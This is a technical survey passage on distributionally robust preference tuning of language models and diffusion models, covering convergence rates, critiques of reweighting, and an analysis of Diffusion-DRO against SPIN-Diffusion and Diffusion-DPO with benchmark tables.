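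Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, look for the worst case within each answer. They split each answer into up to eight spans and give more weight to spans with high losses. With Llama 3 8B, their best version scored 4.4 points higher on a set of competition maths problems than the same reinforcement-learning method without these weights.

The programming experiments used Qwen3 8B. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the two robust versions scored 69.0% and 70.2%, compared with 60.6% for the method without robust weights. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 69.4%, so on this test the robust weights mainly prevented a loss that reinforcement learning caused without them.

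### How much data the worst case needs

The main theoretical results concern log-linear models, in which the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$. Here $\psi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features, and training changes only the parameters $\theta$. If the reference model has the same form, the margin is linear in $\theta$, so the preference loss is convex. Real language models also learn their features, so the results apply to them only loosely.

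For WDPO and KLDPO, Xu and colleagues combine two facts:

1. With $n$ preference pairs, the worst-case loss measured on the data differs from its value for the whole population by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The model fitted to the data therefore comes within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss.
2. If the features of winners and losers differ in enough directions, under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the worst-case loss $L$ curves upwards around its best parameters $\theta^*$: $L(\theta)-L(\theta^*)\ge \tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ for some $c>0$.

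Together they bound the squared error in the parameters by a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the error itself shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 4 times as much data for plain DPO and 16 times as much for the robust methods. KLDPO's bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

Xu and colleagues left open whether a better proof would close the gap. Sahu and Wells (2026) report in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that it does. They obtain a squared error of order $d/n$ for WDPO and KLDPO, which matches the rate for training without a worst case. The slower rate was therefore due to the earlier proof rather than to robust training itself. They also propose a robust method that predicts differences in reward by regression instead of using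 the logistic loss, and report that it beat earlier methods on the emotion and ArmoRM tasks.

For TPO, Jian and Yang prove an $n^{-1/4}$ rate, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. The amount of data in a small group therefore limits how well a group objective can protect it. In Jian and Yang's benchmark, the smallest group had 3% of the data, so with 10,000 pairs in total, the guarantee would be about as strong as one from 300 pairs.

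Mandal and colleagues study computation instead. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case loss, their robust DPO needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, each on a batch of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The total is about $1/\varepsilon^4$ pairs, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as much computation.

Their theorem for the reinforcement-learning stage assumes that the adversary leaves every prompt in a batch with at least some fixed positive weight. A total variation adversary takes weight from the best-performing prompts first. In a batch of 100 prompts, each starts with a weight of 0.01, so at any radius of 0.01 or more the best prompt can lose all its weight, in which case the theorem does not apply.

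All these results describe how quickly training approaches the best robust model. They do not show that this model outperforms plain DPO under any particular shift.

### Whether reweighting changes the ranking

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that worst-case training over reweighted data can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

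The reason is easiest to see if we count only mistakes. Suppose a model ranks a share $e$ of the preference pairs wrongly. With a total variation set of radius $\rho$, the adversary moves weight from correctly ranked pairs to wrongly ranked ones, so the worst-case error is $\min(1,\,e+\rho)$. Under CVaR with fraction $\alpha$, it is $\min(1,\,e/\alpha)$. Both depend only on $e$ and never fall when $e$ rises, so the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. Training uses a smooth loss rather than a count of mistakes, but Hu and colleagues showed that the conclusion still holds for common losses if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

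The objection applies fairly directly to preference accuracy, which depends only on whether the margin has the right sign. It applies less to the generator, because the size of the margin determines how often the model produces each answer or image. In the earlier example where 18 of 25 people preferred one image, plain training and worst-case weights both rank that image first. But if the reference model produces the two images equally often and $\beta=1$, the plain model produces the majority's image 72% of the time and the robust model 62%.

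At $\beta=0.1$, the same margins would lead both models to produce the majority's image more than 99% of the time, so worst-case weights would make almost no difference to what users see. The objection is therefore stronger when $\beta$ is small, as it is in most practical uses of DPO.

The argument also requires that the adversary can reweight individual pairs. If it can only change the shares of known groups, the overall error no longer determines the worst-case error. For example, a model with 10% errors in each of two equal groups has the same average error as one with 2% in one group and 18% in the other, but its worst-group error is lower. Hu and colleagues recommended restricting the adversary through this kind of structure. TPO and group robust preference optimisation do this, but KLDPO does not. The argument also does not cover WDPO, because a Wasserstein adversary changes the examples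 as well as their weights.

### When the model fits every pair

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pointed out that group objectives can have little effect on a large network, because it can fit all its training data almost perfectly. If the loss is near zero on every example, it is also near zero in every group, so the adversary has no high-loss group to give more weight to. The network may still do badly on new examples from a small group, but this won't be visible in the training loss.

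They prevented a perfect fit with strong regularisation, either by placing a large penalty on the network's weights or by stopping training early. Combined with the worst-group objective, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image-classification tasks, with little loss in average accuracy.

Researchers have found the same problem with reweighting in general. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights on examples influence a network early in training but matter less with each further pass through the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for many methods that change the weights during training, very large models end up close to models trained with equal weights. Weak regularisation does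 not help if the model can still fit the training data.

Preference tuning can in principle have this problem. Most pairs have a single recorded winner, so a large enough model can keep raising every margin and push every loss towards zero. With KLDPO at a fixed temperature, the weights then become nearly equal. At temperature 1, pairs with losses of 0.01 and 0.03 differ in weight by only 2%.

Preference tuning is usually short, which works like early stopping. Mandal and colleagues trained their robust DPO model for one pass through the data, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was only 60% to 72%, so many training pairs were probably still hard for the model. The objection matters more for long runs on small datasets.

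Jian and Yang also tested TPO with only its group component switched on, which offers a partial check. After the change in group shares, this version's worst-group accuracy on Qwen2.5 0.5B was 76.8%, against 76.2% for plain DPO. On Llama 3.2 1B, both scored 83.4%. The component that adds small changes to the prompts' embeddings, a form of regularisation, helped much more on Qwen, reaching 80.4% on its own. This is what we would expect from Sagawa and colleagues' argument, although the way Jian and Yang chose the group radius also favoured small values.

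### What should carry over to diffusion models

The findings about label sets should transfer best to image generators, since these sets change only how the loss depends on the margin. A penalty on large margins has the same formula whether the margin comes from word probabilities or denoising errors. But single draws of timestep and noise make DPO-PRO's penalty too large, so a radius that worked on a language model could be too cautious there.

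The convergence rates do not transfer to Diffusion-DPO because they rely on a margin that is linear in the parameters. In Diffusion-DPO, the margin contains the model's squared error on the loser minus its squared error on the winner. Even if the predicted noise were linear in the parameters, this would be the difference of two quadratic functions, which can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The loss is then not convex in general, so the second step of Xu and colleagues' argument fails.

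Gains in preference accuracy are also weak evidence that the generated images are better, because Diffusion-DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected images while its denoising error increases on both.

Sagawa and colleagues' objection may be weaker for image generators. Diffusion training adds fresh noise each time it uses an image, which makes a pair harder to memorise, so the losses stay spread out and the weights remain unequal. However, much of that spread comes from the randomly drawn timestep and noise, so the weights would differ partly for reasons unrelated to the pair. Weighting by a single draw is closer to Jin and colleagues' span-based method than to KLDPO, because it too can emphasise the difficult parts of one output rather than difficult prompts or users.

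Robust reinforcement learning would avoid some of these difficulties. A score model rates the finished image, so a developer could give more weight to prompts with low-scoring images without estimating a preference loss from one timestep. Scores would still vary between images for the same prompt, and if the score model wrongly rated a style low, training would put extra weight on prompts for that style.

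## Diffusion-DRO: ranking expert images above the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning, robust or not, needs a score for every image the generator makes during training. Diffusion-DRO learns from expert demonstrations, which are images treated as good examples, and ranks them above the model's own samples by denoising error. Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Dr. DPO, published the method in October 2025 and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it scored higher than Diffusion-DPO. The derivation starts from a contest between a reward and a generator, but at the paper's settings the printed algorithm comes close to supervised fine-tuning with a stopping rule.

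### A reward from expert images

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which an expert's behaviour is the best possible, then trains a model to maximise that reward. Choi (2025) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert directly and often does badly in situations outside the demonstrations. For an image generator, behaviour cloning is supervised fine-tuning. The classical form of inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because it solves a full reinforcement-learning problem each time the reward changes.

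Wu and colleagues use a max-margin version. Let $\bar x$ be an expert image for the prompt $c$, and let $x$ be an image from the policy, the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model that acts, which here is the generator. The reward has to satisfy a ranking condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r(c,\bar x)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[r(c,x)\big].$$

Training would normally alternate between two steps. One adjusts the reward so that the left side exceeds the right by as much as possible. The other adjusts the policy to increase its reward, which narrows the gap. Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable and needs a lot of tuning, so Wu and colleagues look for a form of reward that makes the policy step unnecessary.

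As in Diffusion-DPO, they give the reward $R$ to a whole denoising path $x_{0:T}$. The policy maximises its expected path reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its paths and those of the reference model. Two models can make the same images by different paths, so the divergence between paths is at least as large as the divergence between images. The path objective is therefore a lower bound on the objective with a penalty on images alone. Its solution has the same form as in DPO:

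$$p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(R(c,x_{0:T})/\beta\big).$$

Wu and colleagues then write the reward itself as a likelihood ratio, using another diffusion model $p_\theta$ with trainable parameters:

$$R_\theta(c,x_{0:T})=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

If we put this reward into the solution, the exponential becomes $Z(c)\,p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$. Both $Z(c)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

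$$p^*=p_\theta .$$

The best policy for this reward is the reward model itself, so training the reward model also trains the generator, with no separate policy step. In principle the special form does not restrict the reward, because every path reward can be written this way for some distribution $p_\theta$, but in practice $p_\theta$ must be one that a diffusion model can represent. *DPAIL* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) similarly avoids separate policy optimisation when training diffusion models to imitate experts who solve a task in several ways.

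### From path rewards to denoising errors

When we put the likelihood ratio into the ranking condition, $Z(c)$ drops out because both sides use the same prompts. This leaves the average log-ratio on expert paths minus the average log-ratio on the policy's paths. These log-ratios reduce to squared errors, as in Diffusion-DPO.

For an expert image, training adds known noise $\bar\epsilon$ to produce $\bar x_t$. The term at timestep $t$ is proportional to

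$$g=\lVert\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(\bar x_t,c,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t,c,t)\rVert^2 .$$

This is the gain on the expert image: how far the trained model's denoising error lies below the reference model's.

A partly denoised image from the policy has no added noise to compare with, because the sampler produced it by starting from static. The policy's own noise prediction $\epsilon_{\text{pol}}$ takes the place of the added noise:

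$$b=\lVert\epsilon_{\text{pol}}-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\text{pol}}-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

with all three predictions made on the same $x_t$. The quantity $b$ is large when the trained model agrees with the policy and the reference model does not. Ranking experts above the policy's samples means making $g-b$ large.

The exact derivation gives each timestep its own weight, but Wu and colleagues set all the weights to one. This is common in diffusion training, though the sum then no longer exactly equals the difference in path rewards. The Diffusion-DPO loss in *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) has a weight that depends on the timestep.

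### The algorithm and the threshold

The algorithm keeps three copies of the generator: the model in training, the policy and the frozen reference model. All three start out identical. Each update then goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt, one of its expert images, a timestep and some noise, and add the noise to the image.
2. Run the policy on the same prompt from pure noise down to that timestep, and keep its noise prediction there.
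3. Compute $g$ on the expert image and $b$ on the policy's partly denoised image.
4. Average the loss $\max(m,\;b-g)$ over the batch and take a gradient step on the model in training.
5. After every $M$ updates, copy the model in training to the policy.

The threshold $m$ is −0.001. Once the gain exceeds $b$ by more than 0.001, the loss stays at −0.001 and its gradient is zero, so the example stops affecting the model. Wu and colleagues chose this threshold to prevent overfitting to examples that the model already ranks correctly.

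For example, if the error on an expert image has fallen by 0.0004 and $b$ is 0.0002, the loss is −0.0002, which is above the threshold of −0.001, so the gradient is not zero. If the error has fallen by 0.0015, $b-g$ is −0.0013, so the loss is clipped to −0.001 and the gradient is zero. These numbers assume that the code averages squared errors over the values in an image. If it sums them, a threshold of 0.001 is so small that an example's gradient would become zero almost as soon as its ranking was correct.

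Wu and colleagues used HPSv2 to score all 1,029,802 distinct prompt-image combinations in Pick-a-Pic v2 and kept the top 500 as expert images. This selection does not directly use the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. But HPSv2 was itself trained on human judgements, so the method uses far more human feedback than one would expect from 500 images.

Training ran for 1,600 updates with a batch size of 256 and used each expert image about 820 times, so a rule for dropping learned examples has many chances to take effect. A run took 20 to 25 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Sampling probably took much of that time, because the sampler in step 2 takes 20 steps to produce a finished image.

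### Copying the policy after every update

Wu and colleagues warn that frequent copying can limit the model's ability to tell expert images from the policy's samples. Yet they set $M=1$, the most frequent copying possible, in all their experiments.

With $M=1$, the model in training and the policy are identical every time the algorithm computes a gradient. The second square in $b$ is then zero, which leaves

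$$b=\lVert\epsilon_{\text{pol}}-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 .$$

This is how far the model's predictions on its own samples have drifted from the reference model's. It does not contain the trainable copy of the network, so it has no gradient. The missing square has no gradient either, because its two terms are equal, which is where a squared difference reaches its minimum. As printed, the term meant to push the model away from its own samples therefore does not do so.

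The cause lies deeper than the denoising formula. For any model, the average gradient of its log-probability over its own samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\int p_\theta(x)\,dx=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

When the reward is a log-likelihood ratio and the policy is fully up to date, inverse reinforcement learning reduces to raising the likelihood of the expert images, which is supervised fine-tuning. Copying the reward model into the policy after every update follows the derivation most closely, because the best policy there equals the reward model. A larger $M$ would let the two differ and give the samples some influence on the gradient, but the policy would then be out of date.

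At the reported settings, each update is therefore an average of supervised fine-tuning gradients over the expert images that have not reached the threshold. The model's samples matter only because the drift decides when an image reaches it. With $d$ for the drift, the image stops counting once

$$g\ge 0.001+d .$$

In the earlier example, a gain of 0.0015 was enough for the image to stop contributing to training when the drift was 0.0002. If the drift rises to 0.0006, the same gain gives a loss of −0.0009 and the image contributes again. Drift away from the reference model therefore prolongs training on the expert images, whereas the Kullback-Leibler penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning would resist the drift.

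The training code may differ in ways that matter from the printed algorithm analysed here. The paper mentions an exponential moving average of the network's weights, with a decay rate of 0.9999, but does not specify whether the policy is this averaged copy. If it is, the policy lags behind the model in training and the push has a gradient. Suppose the averaged copy predicts 0.50 for one value of the noise and the model predicts 0.52. The push then moves the prediction above 0.52, the way the model was already moving, much like momentum. The lag could be long, because with a fixed decay rate and one averaging step per update, the average would still give 85% of its weight to the starting model after 1,600 updates.

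The code may also use one network for both roles and let the gradient pass through both. Training would then reduce the drift directly and pull the model towards the reference. A few lines of code therefore determine whether the same formula leaves the samples without a gradient, pushes the model away from them, or holds it near its starting point.

A simple test of whether the samples help would be to set the drift to zero and train on $\max(m,-g)$, which needs no sampling. Wu and colleagues compared Diffusion-DRO with ordinary supervised fine-tuning for different numbers of expert images, but that comparison changes the threshold and the samples at the same time.

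### How the loss differs from Diffusion-DPO's

Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on 851,000 human preference pairs, each with one image marked as the loser. Diffusion-DRO doesn't need losing images, so it avoids one weakness of pairs. When both images in a pair are good, or both are bad, the label gives little information about what to imitate.

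Wu and colleagues also object to the logistic function in the DPO loss, because it forces Diffusion-DPO to minimise an upper bound. The difference $b-g$ is a plain sum over timesteps and needs no bound. But the threshold reintroduces one, because $\max(m,\cdot)$ is convex, like $-\log\sigma$. Suppose $m=-0.001$ and an expert image has $b-g$ values of −0.003 and 0.0005 at two timesteps. The average, −0.00125, is below the threshold, so a rule applied to the whole image would drop it. Clipping each timestep separately gives an average loss of −0.00025, and training continues at the second timestep.

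The slopes of the two losses also decrease differently. With a scale factor of 2,000, a difference of 0.001 corresponds to a margin of 2 in Diffusion-DPO. At that margin, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.12, down from 0.5 at the start, and it keeps shrinking as the margin grows. In Diffusion-DRO, the slope with respect to the gain stays at 1 until the threshold and is 0 beyond it.

At $M=1$, the printed algorithm also doesn't need the safeguard that Fu and colleagues added to Diffusion-DPO, because its updates include no contribution from the losing image. Only updates for other expert images can raise the error on a given expert image.

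### SPIN-Diffusion and the previous checkpoint

Diffusion-DRO was not the first method to use a diffusion model's own samples as counterexamples. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted a language-model technique called self-play fine-tuning. Their method, SPIN-Diffusion, needs only one good image per prompt and trains in rounds:

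1. Generate an image for each training prompt with the model from the end of the previous round.
2. Train a new model to assign a higher likelihood ratio to the real image than to the generated one, with the previous model as the reference.
3. Use the new model as the generator and reference in the next round.

The theory describes a game between two players. The main player chooses a test function that gives real denoising paths higher values than generated ones. The opponent chooses a generator whose paths have high values under the test function, subject to a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the previous model. Yuan and colleagues restrict the test function to $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_k})$, where $p_{\theta_k}$ is the previous model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The opponent's best response is then $p_\theta$, by the same cancellation as in Diffusion-DRO.

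With a logistic loss, SPIN-Diffusion's practical objective is the Diffusion-DPO loss with the generated image as the loser and the previous model as the reference. The theory also allows a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero and stays there, the same shape as Diffusion-DRO's threshold. The methods differ mainly in when they push the model away from generated images. At the start of a SPIN-Diffusion round, the exact push is zero on average, for the same reason as in Diffusion-DRO, but it grows as the new model moves away from the frozen opponent. In Diffusion-DRO with $M=1$, the opponent is reset to the current model after every update, so the push stays at zero on average.

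Yuan and colleagues prove that training no longer changes the model once its images have the same distribution as the real ones. The likelihood ratios of real and generated images then differ by zero on average, so Jensen's inequality implies that no other model has a lower loss. They also prove that, with suitable weights on the timesteps, another round changes the model whenever supervised fine-tuning could still improve it. Neither result guarantees that the three rounds used in the experiments bring the model close to the real distribution. The quality of the example images also limits how good that target is.

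They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winners in Pick-a-Pic and tested it on 500 prompts. For each prompt they generated five images and kept the one with the highest average over the same four scores that they reported, which raises the results of every method. Their own run of Diffusion-DPO did better than the released model, so it is the stronger baseline:

| Training method | PickScore | HPS (× 100) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
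|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 26.99 | 0.82 | 5.77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.45 | 27.49 | 1.11 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO, their run | 21.89 | 27.53 | 1.05 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 27.28 | 1.01 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 27.51 | 1.11 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 27.59 | 1.12 | 6.25 |

According to the abstract, SPIN-Diffusion exceeds methods based on human feedback on all metrics by the second round. This is true against the released Diffusion-DPO model, but the Diffusion-DPO model trained for the paper still scored slightly higher on HPS. After the third round, SPIN-Diffusion beat that model in 86.8% of comparisons by aesthetic score and in 56% to 62% by the other three scores. The aesthetic score is the weakest evidence of human preference among the four. In a sample of Pick-a-Pic pairs, the image people preferred had the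 higher aesthetic score only 51.9% of the time, compared with 74.1% for PickScore.

Better generators also help to explain the gains. The winners in Pick-a-Pic came from newer or further-tuned models than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could therefore improve simply by imitating them. Diffusion-DRO draws its expert images from the same collection and has the same advantage. The four methods compare as follows:

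| Method | Images to imitate | Images to move away from | When an example loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen images | None | No built-in rule |
| Diffusion-DPO | Winners | Recorded losers | Gradually, as the margin grows |
| SPIN-Diffusion | One good image per prompt | Samples from the previous round's model | Depends on the loss function |
| Diffusion-DRO as printed, $M=1$ | 500 images with the highest scores | None through the gradient | All at once, at the threshold |

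### Two meanings of DRO

The min-max problem behind Diffusion-DRO resembles distributionally robust optimisation on paper. From the policy's side, max-margin training solves

$$\min_{\text{policy}}\;\max_{r}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[r]\Big\}.$$

An adversary picks the reward under which the policy falls furthest short of the experts. If the remaining gap is small, the policy is nearly as good as the experts under every reward the adversary could have picked, including the true one if it is among them. This is a form of robustness to an unknown reward, but the expert images stay fixed, and nothing protects the model if users write different prompts or prefer different images from those HPSv2 scores highly.

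The distance between distributions also has a different role. If the adversary may only use rewards that change at no more than a fixed rate as the image changes, the largest gap is a Wasserstein distance between the policy's images and the experts', and training reduces it. In distributionally robust optimisation, a Wasserstein distance instead limits how far the adversary may move the data. The algorithm also has no adversary, because Wu and colleagues use the same network as the reward model and the policy.

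The threshold is a closer link. It turns the loss into

$$\max(m,\,b-g)=m+\max(b-g-m,\;0),$$

which is the expression inside the CVaR formula with a fixed cut-off. Take four draws with values for $b-g$ of −0.0002, −0.0004, −0.0013 and −0.0020. Only the first two exceed the threshold, so the update averages their gradients with a weight of one quarter each. CVaR over the worst half would give them one half each. The direction is the same and the step is half as long.

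But CVaR keeps the fraction fixed, whereas here it changes with the model. At the start all draws count and the update is the plain average. Later perhaps only the worst 50% count, and then the worst 5%, with a smaller step each time. Nobody sets a radius in advance, and training does not minimise the worst case over any fixed set. The cut-off also applies to single draws of timestep and noise, so the draws that still count may come from hard timesteps rather than hard images.

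| | Distributionally robust optimisation | Diffusion-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low loss under distributions near the data | Images like the experts' |
| What the adversary picks | A distribution of training examples | A reward, in the derivation only |
| Limit on the adversary | Ambiguity set with a radius | The form of the reward |
| When an example has a low loss | Its weight moves to harder examples | It drops out, and other weights stay the same |

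A method with a similar name, diffusion-based DRO (D-DRO), appeared in the same month and does involve a worst-case distribution. Wen and Yang (2025) propose it in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*. They use a diffusion model to define the ambiguity set, so that the adversary can produce examples beyond those in the data while staying consistent with them. D-DRO uses the diffusion model to make another system robust, not to tune image generators on preferences.

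### What a robust version would add

A robust Diffusion-DRO would need an ambiguity set around the distribution of expert images, $\hat P$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,\bar x)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;c,\bar x)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the Diffusion-DRO loss of an expert image, averaged over timesteps, noise and the policy's samples. With a Kullback-Leibler set, each image gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$. The losses are tiny, so the temperature $\tau$ must also be tiny for the weights to differ much. At temperature 1, two images with losses of −0.0002 and −0.001 differ in weight by less than 0.1%. At temperature 0.0005, the first gets 83% of their combined weight.

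This would be easier to run than worst-case weighting of preference pairs. With 500 expert images and 256 used per update, each image appears in about every second update. That is often enough to use a running average of its loss instead of the loss from a single draw.

The loss, however, is a poor guide to which images need more weight. The gain measures improvement over the reference model, so an image that the reference model already handled well can have little gain and a high loss, even though there is little left to learn from it. Drift also distorts the weights. If two images have the same gain of 0.0008 but drifts of 0 and 0.0006, their losses are −0.0008 and −0.0002, and the second gets more weight only because the model has changed more on that prompt. A developer could leave drift out of the weights and compare each image's error with the lowest error that a separately tuned model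 reaches.

Reweighting also cannot make up for prompts that are missing from the 500 images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that selecting images by score favours simple prompts, which tend to yield better images, and that the tuned model may do well only in limited domains. Choosing the best images within each kind of prompt would keep harder subjects in the data, and a worst-group objective could then protect performance on them. The groups could also be images chosen by different score models. Wu and colleagues trained one version on images chosen by HPSv2 and another on images chosen by PickScore. A robust version could train on both selections and give more weight to whichever the model fits worse.

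A Wasserstein set could add images that the collection does not contain. Wang, Zhang and Ding use one in *WILD-Diffusion* to generate new training samples when a diffusion model has little data, as is the case with 500 expert images. They aim to reduce overfitting in general training, not to serve people with different tastes. In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Yi and colleagues instead put a ball of distributions around the noised images. The ball is meant to cover the difference between the noised real images a model sees in training and its own imperfect intermediate images, which it works on during generation. They show that the resulting problem is equivalent to adversarial training, in which the model learns from slightly altered inputs. Diffusion-DRO already generates such intermediate images in step 2, so a robust version could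 use them to estimate how large the ball should be.

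## How Diffusion-DRO compares with plain preference optimisation

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DRO's images score well above Diffusion-DPO's on three of four score models. The lead shrinks sharply when Diffusion-DPO starts from a model already fine-tuned on the same expert images, and a small user study found no clear difference between Diffusion-DRO and that version of Diffusion-DPO. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a comparison that includes Diffusion-DRO, and the published tests cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

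### The test

Wu and colleagues presented Diffusion-DRO at NeurIPS 2025. They tested their tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 held-out prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and on 3,200 prompts from HPDv2, split equally among anime, concept art, paintings and photos.

Each model made five images per prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the median PickScore. HPSv2 had chosen the 500 expert images from Pick-a-Pic v2, so it did not serve as a judge. The judges were PickScore, ImageReward, an aesthetic score and CLIP, which rates only the match to the prompt. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DRO's win rates in percent were:

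| Baseline | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 87.8 | 88.6 | 85.2 | 48.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert images | 71.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, released model | 56.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 78.4 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 41.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 64.0 | 56.2 | 55.0 | 59.0 |

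The paper's introduction mentions a preference rate above 70% by PickScore against state-of-the-art models. That holds for the released Diffusion-DPO but not for SPIN-Diffusion.

Keeping the median image removes much of the random variation between samples, which pushes the PickScore win rates away from 50%. If one model leads by the same amount on every prompt and scores are normally distributed, a 60% win rate between single random images becomes about 68% between medians. A user who generates one image would therefore notice less of a difference than they would expect from the win rates in the table.

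### What the expert images contribute

Giving Diffusion-DPO the same expert images halves the amount by which Diffusion-DRO's win rate exceeds 50% on PickScore, and cuts it by more than four fifths on ImageReward and the aesthetic score. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so win rates of 55.0% and 56.2% are only just distinguishable from a tie.

Most of the gain in average scores also comes from plain imitation of the expert images. ImageReward was 0.18 for the untuned model, 0.76 after supervised fine-tuning on those images and 0.85 after Diffusion-DRO, so imitation accounts for 87% of the gain. The PickScore figures were 20.68, 21.24 and 21.52, so imitation accounts for 67%.

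Supervised fine-tuning does about as well without selecting the best 500 images out of a million. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind α-DPO) reports a supervised fine-tuning baseline on Pick-a-Pic v2. Fine-tuning raised PickScore from 20.75 to 21.37 and ImageReward from 0.10 to 0.63, and it beat Diffusion-DPO on all six of the paper's score models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, imitating good images therefore beats Diffusion-DPO with or without the selection. The selection makes 500 images enough, but it requires scoring the whole collection first.

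Diffusion-DRO still gives different results from supervised fine-tuning on the same images. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's own samples, which serve as negative examples. In the algorithm as printed, however, those samples contribute no gradient at the reported settings. A likelier cause is the threshold that drops images the model has already learned, or else a difference in training settings. If a model stops training on images it has learned, its original association between words and pictures should change less. The CLIP scores fit this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average from 0.337 to 0.329, while the average after Diffusion-DRO was 0.339.

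Wu and colleagues picked the supervised fine-tuning baseline's best checkpoint by its PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, which gives the baseline a small unfair advantage on that metric. A badly chosen stopping point therefore doesn't explain Diffusion-DRO's lead in PickScore. Diffusion-DRO also stayed ahead on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score when they varied the number of expert images.

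### Weak reruns of the baselines

The comparison with Diffusion-DPO from the fine-tuned model is the most informative one, but only if that model was trained well. Wu and colleagues continued training the fine-tuned model with three methods, using the official code for each. Besides Diffusion-DPO, these were Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single images marked as good or bad, and Diffusion-SPO, which compares partly denoised images at each step. The average scores on the Pick-a-Pic prompts were:

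| Model | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.68 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on the expert images | 21.24 | 0.76 |
| Then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.79 |
| Then Diffusion-KTO | 21.25 | 0.76 |
| Then Diffusion-SPO | 20.75 | 0.23 |

Diffusion-KTO had almost no effect, while Diffusion-SPO removed nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning reduces the variety of images that Diffusion-SPO compares. This could explain a lack of improvement, but hardly a return to the level of the untuned model.

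Diffusion-DPO added 0.07 to PickScore here, whereas the released version gained 0.32 over the untuned model. The starting model here may have had less room to improve. But the official settings were chosen for a different starting model, and nothing indicates that anyone adjusted the learning rate or $\beta$ for this one. A better-tuned baseline might bring the 64.0% closer to 50%.

### Score models with similar tastes

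Even when HPSv2 is left out of the judging, the remaining judges are not independent of it. PickScore and HPSv2 both derive from CLIP and were trained on similar kinds of images. Diffusion-DRO raised the average HPSv2 score from 26.88 to 28.38 when trained on images selected using PickScore, and to 28.49 when trained on images selected using HPSv2. Selecting with PickScore therefore produced 93% of the gain that selecting with HPSv2 did.

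The win rates could result from better images or from both score models scoring the same style highly, and they are not enough to determine which.

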